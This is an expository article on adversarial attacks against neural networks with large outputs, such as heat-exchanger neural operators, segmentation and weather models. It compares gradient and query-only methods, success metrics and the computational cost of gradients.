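# Adversarial attacks on models with high-dimensional outputs: gradient methods and query-only methods compared

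## What is being attacked, and what can the attacker see?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small change to the model's input, chosen to make its output badly wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. Many newer models return far larger outputs, such as the velocity of a fluid at thousands of points, a category for every pixel of a street scene, or the state of the whole atmosphere six hours from now.

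In each case the model is a function $f$ that takes a list $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns a list $f(x)$ of $m$ numbers, where $d$ is the input dimension and $m$ the output dimension. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, also a list of $d$ numbers, so that the model receives $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. The attacker searches for the $\delta$ that does the most damage within some limit, rather than adding random noise. For a weather model, $\delta$ might be a set of subtle changes to the measurements that a forecast starts from, which *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) calls adversarial observations.

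### A heat exchanger with 102 inputs and 15,908 outputs

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on neural networks that predict the flow inside a heat exchanger, here a rectangular channel with a heated wall. A conventional physics solver takes 45 to 90 minutes per case on a 16-core processor. The networks approximate the solver's results in about two milliseconds. They are neural operators, which map an input function, in this case the heat flux along the wall, to a whole solution field.

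The input has 102 numbers: the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet, and the heat flux at 100 positions along the wall. The output has 15,908 numbers, which give the pressure and three components of velocity at each of 3,977 mesh points. It does not include temperature, although Roy and colleagues caption one illustration as a temperature field. They built four networks of different design, each with between one and three million parameters, trained them on 1,236 simulations and kept another 310 for testing. These are research models, and no plant uses them.

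Roy and colleagues describe every heat-flux profile as half a sine wave in which only the height varies. The simulations therefore differ in just inlet velocity, inlet temperature and the height of that wave. An attacker who changes one of the 100 flux values gives the network a profile shape that was not in its training data.

### How other models compare

Image classifiers have many inputs and few outputs. *GRAPE* (2026) tests a search method on a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each digit is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so $d = 784$, and the classifier returns ten scores, one per digit. *STROKE* (2026), a query attack on classifiers, uses ImageNet-1k as its main test set. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes of photograph, which models usually take in at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel.

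A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as an image of $C \times H \times W$ values and the output as a map of $H \times W$ labels. It attacks models for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes, and for ADE20K, which has 150. Cityscapes photographs measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so each label map has about 2.1 million entries. Before assigning these labels, the model computes a score for each class at each pixel, close to 40 million scores per photograph.

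Weather models have even larger outputs. *GraphCast* (2022) describes the atmosphere with 227 variables at each of 1,038,240 grid points, or 235,680,480 values per state. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) explains that the model reads two states six hours apart and returns the next one, which is fed back in as input to extend the forecast. To save memory, that study computes gradients through a smaller version with a one-degree grid and 13 pressure levels.

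| Model | Input dimension $d$ | Output dimension $m$ | Outputs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-exchanger neural operator | 102 | 15,908 | 156 |
| Digit classifier (MNIST) | 784 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Photograph classifier (ImageNet-1k) | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.007 |
| Street-scene segmentation (Cityscapes), labels only | 6,291,456 | 2,097,152 | 0.33 |
| GraphCast, one six-hour step, weather states only | 471,360,960 | 235,680,480 | 0.5 |

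The last figure depends on the length of the forecast. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025), GraphCast produces 38 steps from the same two input states, which gives 19 output values for every input value.

The heat exchanger differs from the other examples in having a small input. An attacker can change only 102 input values, compared with millions for a street scene, to affect 15,908 outputs. An attack method that works well here has therefore been tested on a large output but not on a large input dimension $d$, which may cause different problems.

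### Forward passes, backward passes and the Jacobian

A forward pass computes $f(x)$ from $x$, layer by layer. To find which way to push the input, an attacker first reduces the output to one number, the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. For a flow field, the loss could be the mean squared difference from a reference field. A backward pass then computes derivatives from the loss back through the layers to the input. The result is the gradient, a list of $d$ numbers, each of which is the rate at which the loss rises as one input value rises.

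Behind the gradient stands a larger object, the Jacobian $J$. It is a table with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, and the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$. Column $i$ describes how the entire field responds to input $i$. Row $j$ describes how one value in the field depends on all the inputs. Writing $L(x)$ for the loss of the output $f(x)$, and $g$ for the list of $m$ derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, the chain rule gives

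$$\nabla L(x) = J^{\top} g .$$

The heat-exchanger Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries. The Jacobian of a single GraphCast step would have roughly $10^{17}$, far too many to store. The standard gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner) need only the product $J^{\top} g$, which a backward pass computes without constructing the full Jacobian $J$.

### What counts as a small change

Researchers state the limit on the perturbation $\delta$, called the perturbation budget, in one of three norms. The L0 norm counts how many input values change, and an attack that may change at most $k$ of them is $k$-sparse. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of $\epsilon$ lets every input value change by up to $\epsilon$.

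Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on which of these norms is used. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the 102 heat-exchanger inputs by 0.1 standard deviations. The L2 norm of the perturbation is then $0.1 \times \sqrt{102}$, or about 1.01. Shifting a single input by one standard deviation gives almost the same L2 norm, 1.0, but the L0 norm is 1 instead of 102 and the L-infinity norm is 1 instead of 0.1.

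Fields also differ in how they measure the size of a perturbation. Song and colleagues and Roy and colleagues both call their attacks sparse, but they count different things on very different scales. Song and colleagues count changed pixels, each of which holds three input values, and aim for about 5 per cent of the image, or some 105,000 pixels in a full-size Cityscapes photograph. Roy and colleagues allow between one and ten changed inputs. Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, measures perturbations as functions rather than as lists of numbers, so a smooth perturbation stays the same size when the mesh has more points. Its plain L2 length would double on a mesh with four times as many points.

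In addition to their $k$-sparse budget, Roy and colleagues require each altered input to lie within one standard deviation of its average in the training data. This restricts the final value but only loosely limits how far it moves from the original. Near the ends of the channel, the half-sine profile falls to almost zero, yet the lowest flux the rule permits is 6,285 watts per square metre, so any change there is at least one standard deviation and possibly three. Roy and colleagues also say that the altered inputs lie inside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs. This cannot be true once a single flux value has changed, because any weighted average of half-sine profiles is another half-sine. In the running example, a "small" change therefore alters few inputs and keeps each reading plausible, but the resulting profile need not be close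 to those in the data.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can run forward and backward passes. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read what the model returns. Each input and its response count as one query, and an attack that uses only queries is a query-only attack.

How much each answer reveals varies a great deal. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, pointed out that real services are often more restrictive than the usual assumption of full outputs on as many inputs as the attacker likes. They defined three narrower settings: a cap on the number of queries, partial information, and labels only. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, grade the answers in a similar way:

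- the full numerical output, which for a classifier is the score of every class;
- partial scores, for the few highest-ranked classes only;
- the final decision, a single label with no score attached.

In the last of these, the attacker sees only the top label for each query and has no access to the architecture, weights, gradients, scores or training data (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *GuidedRay*). Suya and colleagues give an example of an attacker with even less access, someone writing malware to evade a victim's detector who cannot test anything on that detector beforehand. At the other extreme, they describe an encrypted model running inside a secure enclave on the attacker's own machine, where queries are unlimited but the weights stay hidden.

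These levels of access come from work on classifiers and fit other models loosely. For the heat exchanger, full numerical output means all 15,908 values. A control-room display showing pressure at a handful of points would roughly correspond to partial scores, and an on/off alarm would correspond to a bare decision. For segmentation, *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) defines decision-only access as one predicted label per pixel. Even the most restricted access therefore returns about two million labels for a Cityscapes image, compared with one label from a classifier.

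### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The word "surrogate" can mean either the target of an attack or a tool for carrying it out. Engineers use it for a fast model that stands in for a slow solver, and this is the kind of model that Roy and colleagues attack. Suya and colleagues, like most security researchers, use it for a model that the attacker keeps locally and practises on.

A simulation surrogate is a neural network that imitates a physics solver, and every neural operator mentioned here is one. A substitute model is a model that the attacker holds and uses in place of the target to obtain gradients. An attack computed on a substitute model and then applied to the target is a transfer attack. We name surrogates and substitutes separately because the same attack can involve both. For example, an attacker without access to a plant's simulation surrogate could train a neural operator on similar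 simulations, find a false sensor reading that causes errors in it, and hope the same reading causes errors in the plant's surrogate.

### Access is one choice, search is another

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows and, independently, by how the attack works. They therefore don't equate white-box attacks with gradients or black-box attacks with blind search. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also treats the attacker's knowledge as a separate category in its taxonomy of attacks.

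A query-only attacker can follow gradients by estimating them. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual recipe. The attacker draws $n$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ from a normal distribution, moves the input a small distance $\mu$ along each, and reads off how the loss responds:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\mu u_i) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_i .$$

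Each fraction is the approximate slope of the loss along one direction. Weighting the directions by their slopes and averaging gives, in expectation, the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the loss. One estimate requires $n+1$ queries, one for the starting point and one for each direction. The attacker then follows PGD, using the estimate in place of the true gradient.

Roy and colleagues used the reverse combination. They had the weights of all four heat-exchanger networks and computed their Jacobians, but ran most of their attacks with differential evolution, a gradient-free search that keeps a population of candidate perturbations and combines the better ones. They also ran PGD on the same networks for comparison. Because they had the weights in both cases, the results compare two search methods and do not directly show what an attacker loses by not having the weights.

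Their stated reasons for avoiding gradients mix access with computation. Industrial models are often proprietary, and an outsider cannot run a backward pass through them. With 15,908 outputs, they argue, gradients also take a lot of compute, even for someone who has the weights. If so, query-only methods should become more attractive as models return larger fields. But a gradient step gives a direction for all $d$ inputs at once, while a query-only attacker has to estimate that direction from the answers to many queries.

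Any comparison also depends on how effort is measured. Song and colleagues count one query as equal to one gradient update, although the update needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. An attacker paying for computing time would count differently, as would one worried that too many queries will trigger an alarm. The question is which approach takes less effort, and which succeeds more often, as the output grows from ten scores to hundreds of millions of values.

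## When has an attack on a whole output field succeeded?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it changes the label, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat and any new label is an error. When a model predicts a flow field, its output values shift whenever the input does, and some of that shift is correct because a real fluid also responds to a different inlet velocity. To judge whether an attack has succeeded, a researcher therefore has to choose what to compare the attacked output with and how large a difference counts as failure.

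### Three possible comparisons

Write $F$ for the model under attack and $G$ for the physics solver, whose output counts as the true answer. Sun distinguishes three quantities that an attacker could try to maximise:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x) \rVert$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \lVert F(x+\delta) - G(x) \rVert$$

$$\mathcal{L}_3 = \lVert F(x+\delta) - G(x+\delta) \rVert$$

We call them L1, L2 and L3. They are unrelated to the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, which we always call norms.

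L1 measures how far the attack moves the model's output. L2 compares the attacked output with the true answer for the original input, much as a classifier attack uses the original label. L3 compares it with the true answer for the perturbed input, so only L3 measures the model's error on the input it received.

Suppose the solver gives the true output, $G(x) = 10x$. The attacker raises the input from 1 to 1.1, which moves the true output from 10 to 11. One model follows the solver with a small constant error, $F(x) = 10x + 0.1$. Another always returns 10.

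| Model | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the solver | 10.1 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Always returns 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The attack left the first model exactly as accurate as before and put the second off by 1, although by L1 and L2 the first appears badly damaged and the second untouched.

L1 still carries some information about L3. By the triangle inequality,

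$$\mathcal{L}_3 \ge \mathcal{L}_1 - \lVert F(x) - G(x) \rVert - \lVert G(x+\delta) - G(x) \rVert .$$

A large L1 therefore proves a large error only if the model was accurate to begin with and the true answer moved little.

### What an attack on each objective achieves

Sun ran gradient attacks on all three objectives and scored every result by L3. One set of tests used the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model of a viscous fluid, on 1,024 grid points. The attacked model was a Fourier neural operator, a network that processes its input field partly as a sum of waves. The table gives averages over 50 inputs after 100 attack steps at the largest budget, along with the computing time per step for a batch of 50 inputs.

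| Objective | Mean squared error against the solver ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.02 | – |
| L1 | 0.96 | 0.008 |
| L2 | 0.89 | 0.009 |
| L3, ignoring the solver's gradient | 0.85 | 0.167 |
| L3, with the solver's gradient | 7.09 | 0.630 |

The network was slightly more accurate on inputs altered by the L1 and L2 attacks than on the original inputs. These attacks found changes to which the network and the fluid both respond strongly and in similar ways. The full L3 attack found changes to which they respond differently, and these changes tended to be more jagged.

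The row that ignores the solver's gradient explains where the attack gets its strength. Let $e = F(x+\delta) - G(x+\delta)$ be the current error field, and let $J_F$ and $J_G$ be the Jacobians of the model and the solver. The gradient of half the squared L3 is

$$(J_F - J_G)^{\top} e .$$

The weaker variant reruns the solver at every step to compute the current error, but the direction it follows, $J_F^{\top} e$, ignores how the true answer changes with the input. On Burgers, it did no better than L1 and took twenty times as much computing time.

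L3 also produced the largest errors on the other two problems that Sun tested. In Darcy flow, a model of fluid seeping through a porous material, the attacker flips grid cells between two permeabilities. With 875 flips, L3 produced the largest error on each of the 20 inputs. The third problem was two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow on a 256 by 256 grid. In one example, the full L3 attack raised the loss from 34.82 to 263.9, about 7.6 times its starting value. This is close to the average for that budget. Over 20 inputs, the final error averaged 277 for attacks on L3, 119 for L1 and 70 for L2.

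Full L3 does not always do best. At the largest Navier–Stokes budget, a variant that dropped part of the solver's gradient reached a slightly higher average (330 against 325). A gradient describes the error only near the current input, so following it exactly may not lead to the worst input within a large budget.

### Why L3 costs more

Even a query-only attacker can compute L1, because it requires only the model's outputs. L3 requires a solver run for every perturbed input. One run takes 45 to 90 minutes for the heat exchanger, so the solver runs for a 100-step attack would take 75 to 150 hours.

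The gradient of L3 requires $J_G^{\top} e$ as well as $J_F^{\top} e$. To compute $J_G^{\top} e$, the attacker needs either a differentiable solver, which can run a backward pass, or separate adjoint code. The backward pass uses intermediate flow states that a forward run can discard after computing the next one, so the solver must store or recompute them.

Sun's Navier–Stokes solver takes 4,000 time steps, and one attack step through it used about 20.7 GiB of memory. Storing only every twentieth state and recomputing the rest cut this to 5.3 GiB but lengthened the attack step from 7.2 to 8.3 seconds. The Darcy problem has no time steps, and a full L3 step took less than twice as long as an L1 step on it.

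An attacker whose solver has no backward pass could estimate the gradient by nudging each input value up and down. On the 256 by 256 grid, this would take 131,072 solver runs per attack step. At the 1.84 seconds Sun measured for one forward run, a single gradient would take about 67 hours.

### Replacing the true answer with something cheaper

Adesoji and Chen (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, tried to maximise L3 on the same three kinds of flow. For Navier–Stokes, they ran the solver on the perturbed input. They could not do this for Burgers and Darcy flow, because the networks took in coarsened fields and the solver needed full-resolution ones. Instead, they generated 5,000 random full-resolution fields for Burgers and 10,000 for Darcy, coarsened them, and found the one closest to each perturbed input. They then used the solver's output for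 that field to approximate the true answer.

The neighbour can be a poor match. Adesoji and Chen note that a perturbed Burgers input can look very different from its closest field, and that 10,000 fields may be too few for Darcy flow. Any gap between the neighbour's solution and the correct one then counts as the network's error. They found that the measured error grew faster than the budget for Burgers and Darcy flow, but slower than the budget for Navier–Stokes, the one case with an exact reference. They suggest that the exact solver is one possible reason for the difference. But their conclusion describes the Navier–Stokes growth as seemingly cubic, which contradicts their results section, so the study is weak evidence about which flow is most fragile.

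A larger collection of neighbours helps little. Each stored solution supplies a value without the solver's gradient. Sun repeated the idea on Burgers with 200, 2,000 and 20,000 stored solutions. At the largest budget, the attacks reached errors of 1.62, 1.65 and 1.80 (in the units of the table above), compared with 7.09 for full L3.

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) attacked a standard network on Burgers and raised its relative L2 error from 3.27 per cent on clean inputs to 12.15 per cent. They ran the solver on the perturbed inputs, so this result does not depend on assuming that the true solution barely changes. Making that assumption would save computation. They argue that a small change to the input of a well-behaved equation changes its solution only slightly, so a large swing in the prediction must come from the network. But continuity alone doesn't determine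 how small the change in the solution is, and their perturbations reached 30 to 60 per cent of the input's typical peak.

### How far the true answer moves in turbulence

Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, directly measured how much the true answer moves when the input is perturbed. They studied three-dimensional turbulence on a grid of 128 points per side, with velocity and pressure at each point, so the input and output each contain about 8.4 million numbers. Their network, a convolutional U-Net, advances the flow by one short time step. They perturbed a state by a thousandth of its length and recorded the factor by which one step of the network, and one step of the solver, multiplied the perturbation.

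| Direction of the perturbation | True dynamics | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |
| The network's own prediction error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Random noise | 0.417 | 1.04 |

The worst directions for the network and the fluid were almost perpendicular. If 1.036 is close to the fluid's true maximum, the fluid cannot account for the network's response, and the network's error field must change by at least $2.86 - 1.04 = 1.82$ times the size of the perturbation along the network's worst direction. Knowing the true system's sensitivity here makes it possible to use a measurement of L1 as evidence about L3 without running the solver for each attack. However, 1.036 comes from a search, which may have missed a more sensitive direction.

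These factors matter because the network's output becomes its next input. Across seven versions of the network, Dai and colleagues found that those with higher worst-direction amplification tended to break down sooner (rank correlation −0.93). All five versions with a factor above 2 failed within 76 steps. The researchers acknowledge that seven versions are too few to establish a general law.

### Success rates depend on the threshold

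Researchers often turn whichever comparison they choose into a success rate by setting a threshold. Roy and colleagues, who use L1 for the heat exchanger, count an attack as successful if the relative L2 error exceeds 30 per cent, though they also report other thresholds. The table gives the percentage of 310 test cases in which changing a single input was enough for the attack to succeed.

| Network | Above 10% error | Above 20% | Above 30% | Above 40% |
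|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 100 | 55.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| NOMAD | 87.0 | 54.2 | 8.6 | 0 |
| S-DeepONet | 100 | 51.9 | 17.1 | 0 |
| POD-DeepONet | 100 | 71.3 | 24.5 | 0 |

The same attack on MIMONet always succeeds or never does, depending on the threshold. The threshold also changes how the networks rank, with S-DeepONet having the lowest success rate at 20 per cent and the second highest at 30. An attack with a success rate of zero can still come close to the threshold. The largest error that Roy and colleagues found for MIMONet at any budget was 38.3 per cent, just below the threshold in the last column.

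A success rate also depends on how well the attacker searched. On POD-DeepONet at the 20 per cent threshold, success fell from 73.6 per cent with three changed inputs to 71.9 per cent with five. Any attack that changes three inputs is also allowed when the limit is five, so the five-input search must have missed some successful attacks.

For a safety engineer, the threshold should depend on how the prediction is used. It could be, for example, the pressure error at which an operator would make a wrong decision. A round number like 30 per cent makes networks easy to compare, but a plant is not necessarily safe below it or in danger above it.

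### Averages can hide a local failure

A relative L2 error summarises the whole field in one number, so it doesn't show how the error is distributed. Suppose every value in a field is 1. An error of 30 per cent could mean that every value is off by 0.3, or that 9 per cent of the values are off by 1 and the rest are perfect, since $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$. If only 40 of the heat exchanger's 15,908 values were off by 1, the error would be about 5 per cent, too small to meet any of the thresholds above, even if those 40 values were next to the hottest part of the wall.

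Roy and colleagues report that heat-exchanger attacks that passed the 30 per cent threshold caused errors of 53 to 73 per cent in pressure, but 15 to 49 per cent in the two velocity components across the channel. In one three-input attack on S-DeepONet, the error in one velocity component exceeded the whole normal range of values in some places. An attacker can target one region by including only that region in the loss. In segmentation, pixel accuracy can similarly stay high while a small object disappears from the output.

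An average can also hide errors at small scales. The turbulence U-Net had an error of about 5 per cent after one step, but Dai and colleagues found that at the finest scales its error was up to three times as large as the signal. Those scales hold so little of the flow's energy that they barely affect the average.

Over a long forecast of a chaotic flow, even L3 stops being informative. Two solver runs that started 0.1 per cent apart had a correlation below 0.5 after ten turnover times (a turnover time is how long a large eddy takes to turn over). So even without an attack, a very good model would end up far from the solver's answer. For long runs, Dai and colleagues instead check whether the flow remains physically possible. They record a failure when the flow's total energy leaves a wide band around its starting value, or when the field almost stops changing. Both checks are needed. One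 Fourier neural operator, for example, kept its energy within the band for 408 steps but had frozen by step 17.

### Attacks with a chosen kind of failure

A targeted attack on a classifier aims for a particular wrong label. When the model outputs a field, the attacker can choose a false field $y^{*}$ and minimise $\lVert F(x+\delta) - y^{*} \rVert$, or aim for a property of the output, such as a low reading at one sensor. The attacker needs only the model's output to check whether such a goal has been met.

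Dai and colleagues designed three attacks based on the ways their turbulence model fails. One makes the network return its input almost unchanged, another makes it amplify small differences, and the third makes its output break physical laws by compressing an incompressible fluid or changing its total energy. Each attack takes 30 gradient steps through the network, with a perturbation 5 per cent as large as the state. The solver runs only afterwards, to compute the correct next states as training data.

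They then retrained the network on 66 attacked states and counted how many steps it ran before failing. The original network lasted 13 steps, the network retrained on a mixture of the three goals lasted 76, and the network retrained on states chosen to maximise the error against the solver lasted 45. This does not show that targeted goals beat L3, because the error-maximising attack reran the solver at every step but ignored its gradient, the same shortcut that made L3 ineffective in Sun's Burgers tests. The experiment also measured how useful the attacked states were for training, which may differ from how much damage they did.

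## Does a larger output make each gradient more expensive?

An attack needs the gradient of only one number, the loss, and computing that gradient takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a forward pass, however many outputs feed into the loss. Roy and colleagues claim instead that 15,908 outputs make gradients slow to compute. They report that one step of FGSM, an attack that needs a single gradient, takes about 50 milliseconds, against 2 milliseconds for a forward pass. If they were right about the effect of output size, gradient attacks on weather models with hundreds of millions of outputs would be impractical.

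### A backward pass worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden values and three outputs. It adds and subtracts the inputs, squares the results and combines the squares:

$$s_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad s_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_1 = s_1^2, \quad h_2 = s_2^2$$

$$y_1 = h_1 + h_2, \quad y_2 = h_1 - h_2, \quad y_3 = 2h_2$$

For the input $(1, 2)$, the forward pass gives $s = (3, -1)$, then $h = (9, 1)$, then $y = (10, 8, 2)$. If the reference field is $(9, 6, 3)$, the output errors are 1, 2 and −1, and the loss, half the sum of their squares, is 3.

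The backward pass starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For this loss they are simply the errors, so $g = (1, 2, -1)$. A bar over a value denotes the derivative of the loss with respect to that value. Working back one layer at a time:

$$\bar h_1 = 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2 + 0\cdot(-1) = 3, \qquad \bar h_2 = 1\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot(-1) = -3$$

$$\bar s_1 = 2s_1\bar h_1 = 18, \qquad \bar s_2 = 2s_2\bar h_2 = 6$$

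$$\bar x_1 = \bar s_1 + \bar s_2 = 24, \qquad \bar x_2 = \bar s_1 - \bar s_2 = 12$$

The gradient is $(24, 12)$. As a check, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.01 raises the loss from 3 to about 3.245, a slope of 24.5.

The three outputs appear only in the first line, where the backward pass adds up their contributions. After that, it computes one number for each value in the network. A fourth output would add one term to each of the two sums, but it would also add work to the forward pass, so the ratio of backward-pass work to forward-pass work would barely change.

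Computing derivatives from the loss back to the inputs is called reverse mode. It never constructed the Jacobian, which for this network is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 8 \\ 8 & 4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out $J^{\top}g$ gives $(24, 12)$ again, but only after working out six entries that the attacker has no use for.

Forward mode starts from one input and follows the computation forward, tracking how fast each later value changes with that input. When $x_1$ rises, $s_1$ and $s_2$ both rise at rate 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ change at rates 6 and −2, and the outputs change at rates 4, 8 and −4. The last three rates are the first column of $J$, and a second sweep, starting from $x_2$, gives the other column. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* that forward mode builds a Jacobian column by column and reverse mode builds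 it row by row. Reverse mode would need three sweeps here, one for each output.

The reduction in computation comes from the order of multiplication. Suppose a network has 102 inputs, one hidden layer of 256 values and 15,908 outputs. Its Jacobian is the product of a 15,908-by-256 table and a 256-by-102 table. Multiplying the two tables first and then applying $g$ takes about 417 million multiplications. Applying $g$ to the larger table first gives a list of 256 numbers, which is then multiplied by the smaller table, for a total of 4.1 million multiplications.

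### The cheap gradient principle

Sapienza and colleagues call the general rule by its usual name, the cheap gradient principle. Computing a gradient takes less than a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, and that constant does not depend on the number of inputs.

Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) give the proof in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*. A computer evaluates the loss as a long list of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, each with only a few arguments. The backward pass visits each link between an operation and one of its arguments once, where it computes a local derivative, multiplies and adds. For a product $w = uv$, the forward pass does one multiplication and the backward pass does two, $v\bar w$ and $u\bar w$. The total work is therefore a fixed multiple of the work in the forward pass. This multiple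 depends on which elementary operations the program may use, not on the number of inputs or how the program connects the operations.

This theorem concerns functions that return a single number, such as the loss, so the output dimension $m$ does not appear in it. The 15,908 field values are intermediate results in computing the loss, like $h_1$ and $h_2$ above. Computing the loss from them takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per value, or about 48,000 operations. MIMONet does more than two billion multiplications to produce the field, based on the layer sizes that Roy and colleagues report.

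Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) state in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the constant is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. They also timed the evaluation of a formula for the free energy of a fluid mixture. Computing its gradient took 2.2 times as long as evaluating the formula with 8 inputs and 2.0 times as long with 50. Estimating the gradient by nudging each input in turn took 7 times as long with 8 inputs and 29 times as long with 50.

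These multiples count arithmetic operations. The multiple for running time can be higher, because a backward pass must also record intermediate values and read them back. In *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022), Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues say that reverse mode in practice takes 5 to 10 times as long as running the function, and that this varies greatly between programs. Baur and Strassen proved a version of the principle in 1983 with a constant of exactly 3, but they counted only multiplications and divisions in which neither argument is a constant. Gasnikov and colleagues therefore warn against treating this result as a guarantee that a gradient takes at most three times as long as a forward pass.

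The theorem also requires each elementary operation in the program to have a derivative that takes little computation. It does not apply if one of those operations is a call to an outside software package, as when an attacker needs derivatives of the commercial solver that generated the heat-exchanger data. The four networks meet the condition because they consist of standard layers.

The loss reduces the output field of a heat-exchanger network to one number, so the attacker differentiates a function with 102 inputs and one output. Reverse mode needs one sweep to do this, while forward mode needs 102. A large output may look like a problem because of a well-known rule of thumb that reverse mode is better when a function has far fewer outputs than inputs, and forward mode is better in the opposite case. The heat-exchanger networks have 156 outputs for every input, but the rule would only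 count against reverse mode if the attacker were computing the whole Jacobian.

### What 50 milliseconds would pay for

With a forward pass of 2 milliseconds and a constant of 3, each sweep takes about 6 milliseconds.

| What the attacker computes | Sweeps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one loss | 1 in reverse mode | 6 ms |
| Full Jacobian, column by column | 102 in forward mode | 0.6 s |
| Full Jacobian, row by row | 15,908 in reverse mode | 95 s |

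The last row is the only one where the number of outputs multiplies the computing time. The reported 50 milliseconds is about 1/1,900 of the time in that row, so the gradient step was not slowed by a separate pass for each output.

The two Jacobian times hold only if the sweeps run one after another. A graphics processor can run many at once, and sweeps can share work. In the free-energy test, forward mode with 50 inputs took less than 8 times as long as evaluating the formula. Running 50 separate sweeps, each taking 2 to 3 times as long as the formula, would have taken 100 to 150 times as long. A well-written forward-mode Jacobian might therefore take much less than 0.6 seconds. The time would still depend on the 102 inputs and not on how many sweeps the outputs would need.

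For their sensitivity analysis, Roy and colleagues wanted only the length of each of the Jacobian's 102 columns. They estimated these lengths with 30 random projections per test case instead of computing all 15,908 rows. In the usual form of this technique, each projection is a backward pass that starts from a random list $v$ of $m$ numbers in place of $g$. The square of entry $i$ in $J^{\top}v$ then equals, on average, the squared length of column $i$. Thirty such passes would take about 0.2 seconds at 6 milliseconds each.

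### Where the rest of the time might have gone

A 50-millisecond step takes 25 times as long as the forward pass, well above the typical 2 to 3 times and above the practical range of 5 to 10. Timings for the individual networks help narrow down the causes. Roy and colleagues report how long 100 steps of PGD, which repeats small gradient steps, took on each network. Dividing by 100 gives the following times per step.

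| Network | Forward pass (ms) | One gradient step (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.8 | 42 | 23 |
| NOMAD | 2.3 | 47 | 20 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.5 | 38 | 25 |
| S-DeepONet | 2.1 | 517 | 246 |

All four networks predict the same 15,908 values, so output size cannot explain why one takes more than ten times as long per step as the others.

S-DeepONet is the only model with a recurrent layer, which reads the 100 heat-flux values one at a time and updates an internal state after each. Its backward pass must go through those 100 updates in order, so a graphics processor cannot do them in parallel. Roy and colleagues blame its time on an incompatibility between this layer's backward pass and cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast neural-network routines, so the attack may have used slower code. This would explain S-DeepONet's time but not the ratios of 20 to 25 for the other three models.

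Software overhead is a plausible reason these gradient steps take so much longer than the forward passes. Every step of an attack spends a fixed amount of time on tasks such as launching each operation on the graphics processor and moving data to and from it, and this time is a large share of the total when the network itself needs only 2 milliseconds. MIMONet runs a large decoder at every mesh point, while POD-DeepONet predicts 160 coefficients and multiplies them by a stored table, which takes roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic. MIMONet would therefore be far slower if arithmetic dominated, but their forward passes take 1.8 and 1.5 milliseconds, and their gradient steps take 42 and 38.

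The gradient-free attacks also seem to have overhead. With one altered input, the search tests 40 candidates in each of up to 150 generations, for a maximum of about 6,000 forward passes, and Roy and colleagues report that it takes 30 seconds. That is 5 milliseconds per candidate, more than twice the reported time for a forward pass, even though the code evaluates each generation as a batch. If the search stopped early, the time per candidate was higher. A gradient step of 50 milliseconds takes 10 times as long as testing one candidate at 5 milliseconds, which is at the top of the practical range.

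The number of restarts could also matter. Roy and colleagues ran PGD with random restarts, each starting from a new random perturbation, but they do not report how many. If the times cover three full runs of 100 steps, a MIMONet step took about 14 milliseconds, or 8 times its forward pass. Restarts could not lengthen a single FGSM step if it was timed directly. But 100 steps of 50 milliseconds take exactly the 5 seconds reported for PGD, so they may have calculated one figure from the other.

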